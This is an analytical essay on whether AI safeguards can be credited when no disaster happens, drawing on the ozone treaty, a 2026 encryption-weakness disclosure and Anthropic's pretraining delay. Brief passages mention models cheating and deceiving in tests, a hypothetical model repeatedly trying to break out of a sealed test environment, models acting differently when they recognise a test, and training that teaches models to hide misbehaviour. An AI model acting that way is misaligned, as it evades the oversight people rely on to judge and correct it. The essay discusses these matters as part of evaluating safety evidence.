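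The argument also depends on the safeguards working. Bryan points out that the year 2000 problem had a known fix, while AI risk has none. For advocates who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, failure is a more urgent worry than looking foolish if the safeguards work.

### Who can claim credit for a quiet outcome

People whose warnings were wrong can also claim that the warnings prevented the disaster. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the fear of AI with older predictions of doom, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". Mueller considers Morgenthau's claim alarmism, but someone else could reply that fear of nuclear war produced the treaties and hotlines that prevented it. The absence of a third world war is consistent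 with both explanations.

AI companies could claim credit just as easily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He may be right, but a company that believes this could attribute any decade without an AI disaster to its own good choices. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous. If so, cautious hospitals and power companies might deserve much of the credit.

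A calculation shows how little the absence of a disaster proves. Suppose an undecided person thinks the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, each advanced model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 2% chance with them. If it is imaginary, no model can cause one. The table gives the person's confidence that the danger is real after a run of models without a disaster.

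| | After one model | After ten models |
|---|---|---|
| **All had safeguards** | 49% | 45% |
| **None had safeguards** | 44% | 10% |

If ten models with good safeguards cause no harm, that is very weak evidence that the danger was imaginary, and an advocate who can point to nothing else has given people a slight reason to worry less. Advocates need other evidence to show that the danger was real and that the safeguards prevented harm.

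### Why the ozone treaty got credit

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a rare case of prevention that people widely recognise as a success. Scientists knew how the damage happened. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would split off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules, because it is free to react again after breaking one up.

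They could also measure the damage. In 1985 three British scientists reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, the month countries signed the treaty, research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the reaction, was highest.

In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. They found that if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, the world would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. Nobody can observe that world, but the simulation used chemistry that scientists had already checked against real measurements.

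Emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, rose after 2012, which provided a small test of what happens when people ignore the treaty. Monitoring stations detected the rise, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

Only parts of this exist for AI. AI agents have misbehaved in real incidents, but there is no agreed measure of how close those incidents came to a loss of control. Researchers have theories about how AI could come to pursue unintended goals, and they have seen models cheat and deceive in tests. They disagree about whether and how this could lead to human extinction. Forecasters have models of how soon AI will reach certain abilities, but these models don't estimate how much harm a particular safeguard prevents.

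The ozone hole alarmed people but was mild enough to leave time for a treaty. There may be no such warning with AI. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to these questions to come too late. If he is right about the timing, advocates will have to rely on evidence about smaller dangers.

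### The weaknesses in today's encryption

One smaller danger came to light on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the encryption in use today.

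Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the finding the next day, before the companies had identified themselves. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid but there was "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They had planned to switch to the newer standards in several years, but moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

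If the switch to post-quantum protection succeeds, the public will see nothing happen. Many people won't notice the precaution, since about 70% of British internet traffic already has it and automatic updates will bring it to many others. They may instead remember a confusing week. In *Confused by warnings?*, Kobie (2026) described the NSA as contradicting the rest of the US government, which saw no immediate threat. Anthropic had also just published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards. The conflicting warnings rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

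The official messages were compatible, because a lock that may fail in a few years is worth replacing now. But by 2030, someone who remembers only the scare could easily call it a false alarm.

This warning will be easier to check than most, because once enough systems have switched to new encryption, the companies could publish the method and let anyone try it on the old encryption. How easy the check is depends on the attack, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier findings. If an attack takes a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. If it only makes codebreaking somewhat faster, outsiders may need a computer-checked proof, and experts to confirm that it proves the right claim.

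Anthropic has published such work before. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication was much safer than it would be now. For the December findings, a useful record would include:

- a cryptographic hash of the findings, published now, like the ones Anthropic published for unrepaired software flaws in April (the joint statement mentions none)
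- a date or condition for publishing the methods
- the computing cost of an attack, to separate a practical danger from a theoretical one
- the dates on which important systems switched, and what happened to those that had not.

Even this record would show only that someone could have broken the encryption, not that anyone would have. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others might have found them too. The record would also have to separate the effect of this warning from that of older plans, because governments already wanted the switch as a defence against quantum computers. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

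A lack of visible harm could also hide a failure. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain one of national security rather than ordinary crime, and a spy agency that could read other people's messages would not announce it.

Some related warnings will be harder to judge. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If hospitals and water companies improve their defences and few attacks succeed, there will be no single piece of evidence to show people that the danger was real.

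### Anthropic's six-week delay

The effect of another precaution announced that week may never be visible. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports him saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that someone would need to copy it).

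If the model comes out in 2027 and behaves well, nobody can say whether the version that would have started training in November would have behaved worse, because nobody will have trained it.

Outsiders can observe some of the effort to reduce risk. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Outsiders can also estimate how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calculates a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

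Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimated that continuing this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

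These estimates measure time rather than safety. Six weeks of security work could matter far more than a three-day delay if it stopped someone from stealing the model, but it might not matter at all if nobody was trying to. Anthropic could make the benefit easier to judge by publishing the standard it failed to meet in November, along with test results from before and after the work. It could also let outsiders try to break in at both points. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded outside evaluators, who could confirm the results.

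There are also reasons to be suspicious. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, but it makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether AI companies should police themselves, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

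### What could show that a safeguard prevented harm

Disclosed incidents and near misses are the closest thing AI has to measurements of the ozone hole. If developers reported how often agents broke their rules per million tasks, a fall in that rate after they introduced a safeguard would be some evidence that the safeguard worked. Raw counts would mislead because better monitoring finds more incidents, as it did with side effects of the 1976 flu vaccine. A falling rate can also mislead if training has taught a model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it.

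Tests with and without safeguards are stronger evidence. Suppose researchers gave the same model the same task 1,000 times in a sealed environment, and it tried to break out 40 times without a safeguard and twice with one. They would have good evidence that the safeguard prevented most of those attempts. Engineers did something similar when they set computers' clocks forward before 2000. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post by a software maintenance specialist, presents that work as an example for AI. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do without safeguards.

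Developers who skip safeguards provide a natural comparison with those who use them. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* points out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released large models, many with very limited safety training by the American standards of 2023, and no worldwide disaster followed. As in the calculation above, this is better evidence about the risk than the absence of disaster among careful developers. It counts against any claim that only safety training prevented a catastrophe from models of that size.

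Comparing careless companies with careful ones gives much weaker evidence about more capable models. The careless companies may also have had less at risk, as with countries that did little about the year 2000 problem. The comparison works only for harms that leave other people unaffected. If one careless company could lose control of a superintelligence, its failure would also harm the careful companies, and nobody might survive to make the comparison.

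### Why good evidence might not persuade people

Most of this evidence would come from companies that benefit if people believe it. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger doubted Anthropic's support for having the option to pause AI development. He recalled that some of the same people had worried about GPT-2, which now "seems quaint", and noted that a pause would suit a company already earning billions. He accepted that they might be right this time. He is only one reader and might have been just as cynical without GPT-2, but he did treat an old precaution as a reason to doubt a new one.

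Other critics object to the politics of preparation, so a successful test would not answer them. Vighi's *Preparedness* (2026) suggests that warnings of an AI-driven cyber crisis may protect the economic interests that created the risk. AI companies do sell tools to defend against attacks that AI has made easier, and that would be true even if the tools worked perfectly.

Even excellent evidence leaves some people unconvinced, including at least one critic who has cited ozone depletion as an exaggerated scare.

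The ozone treaty survived anyway. Governments kept measuring the gases, and few companies had much reason to want CFCs back once manufacturers had found substitutes. But AI companies could save money and move faster by dropping some of their safeguards, which would give them a reason to believe that the danger had passed.
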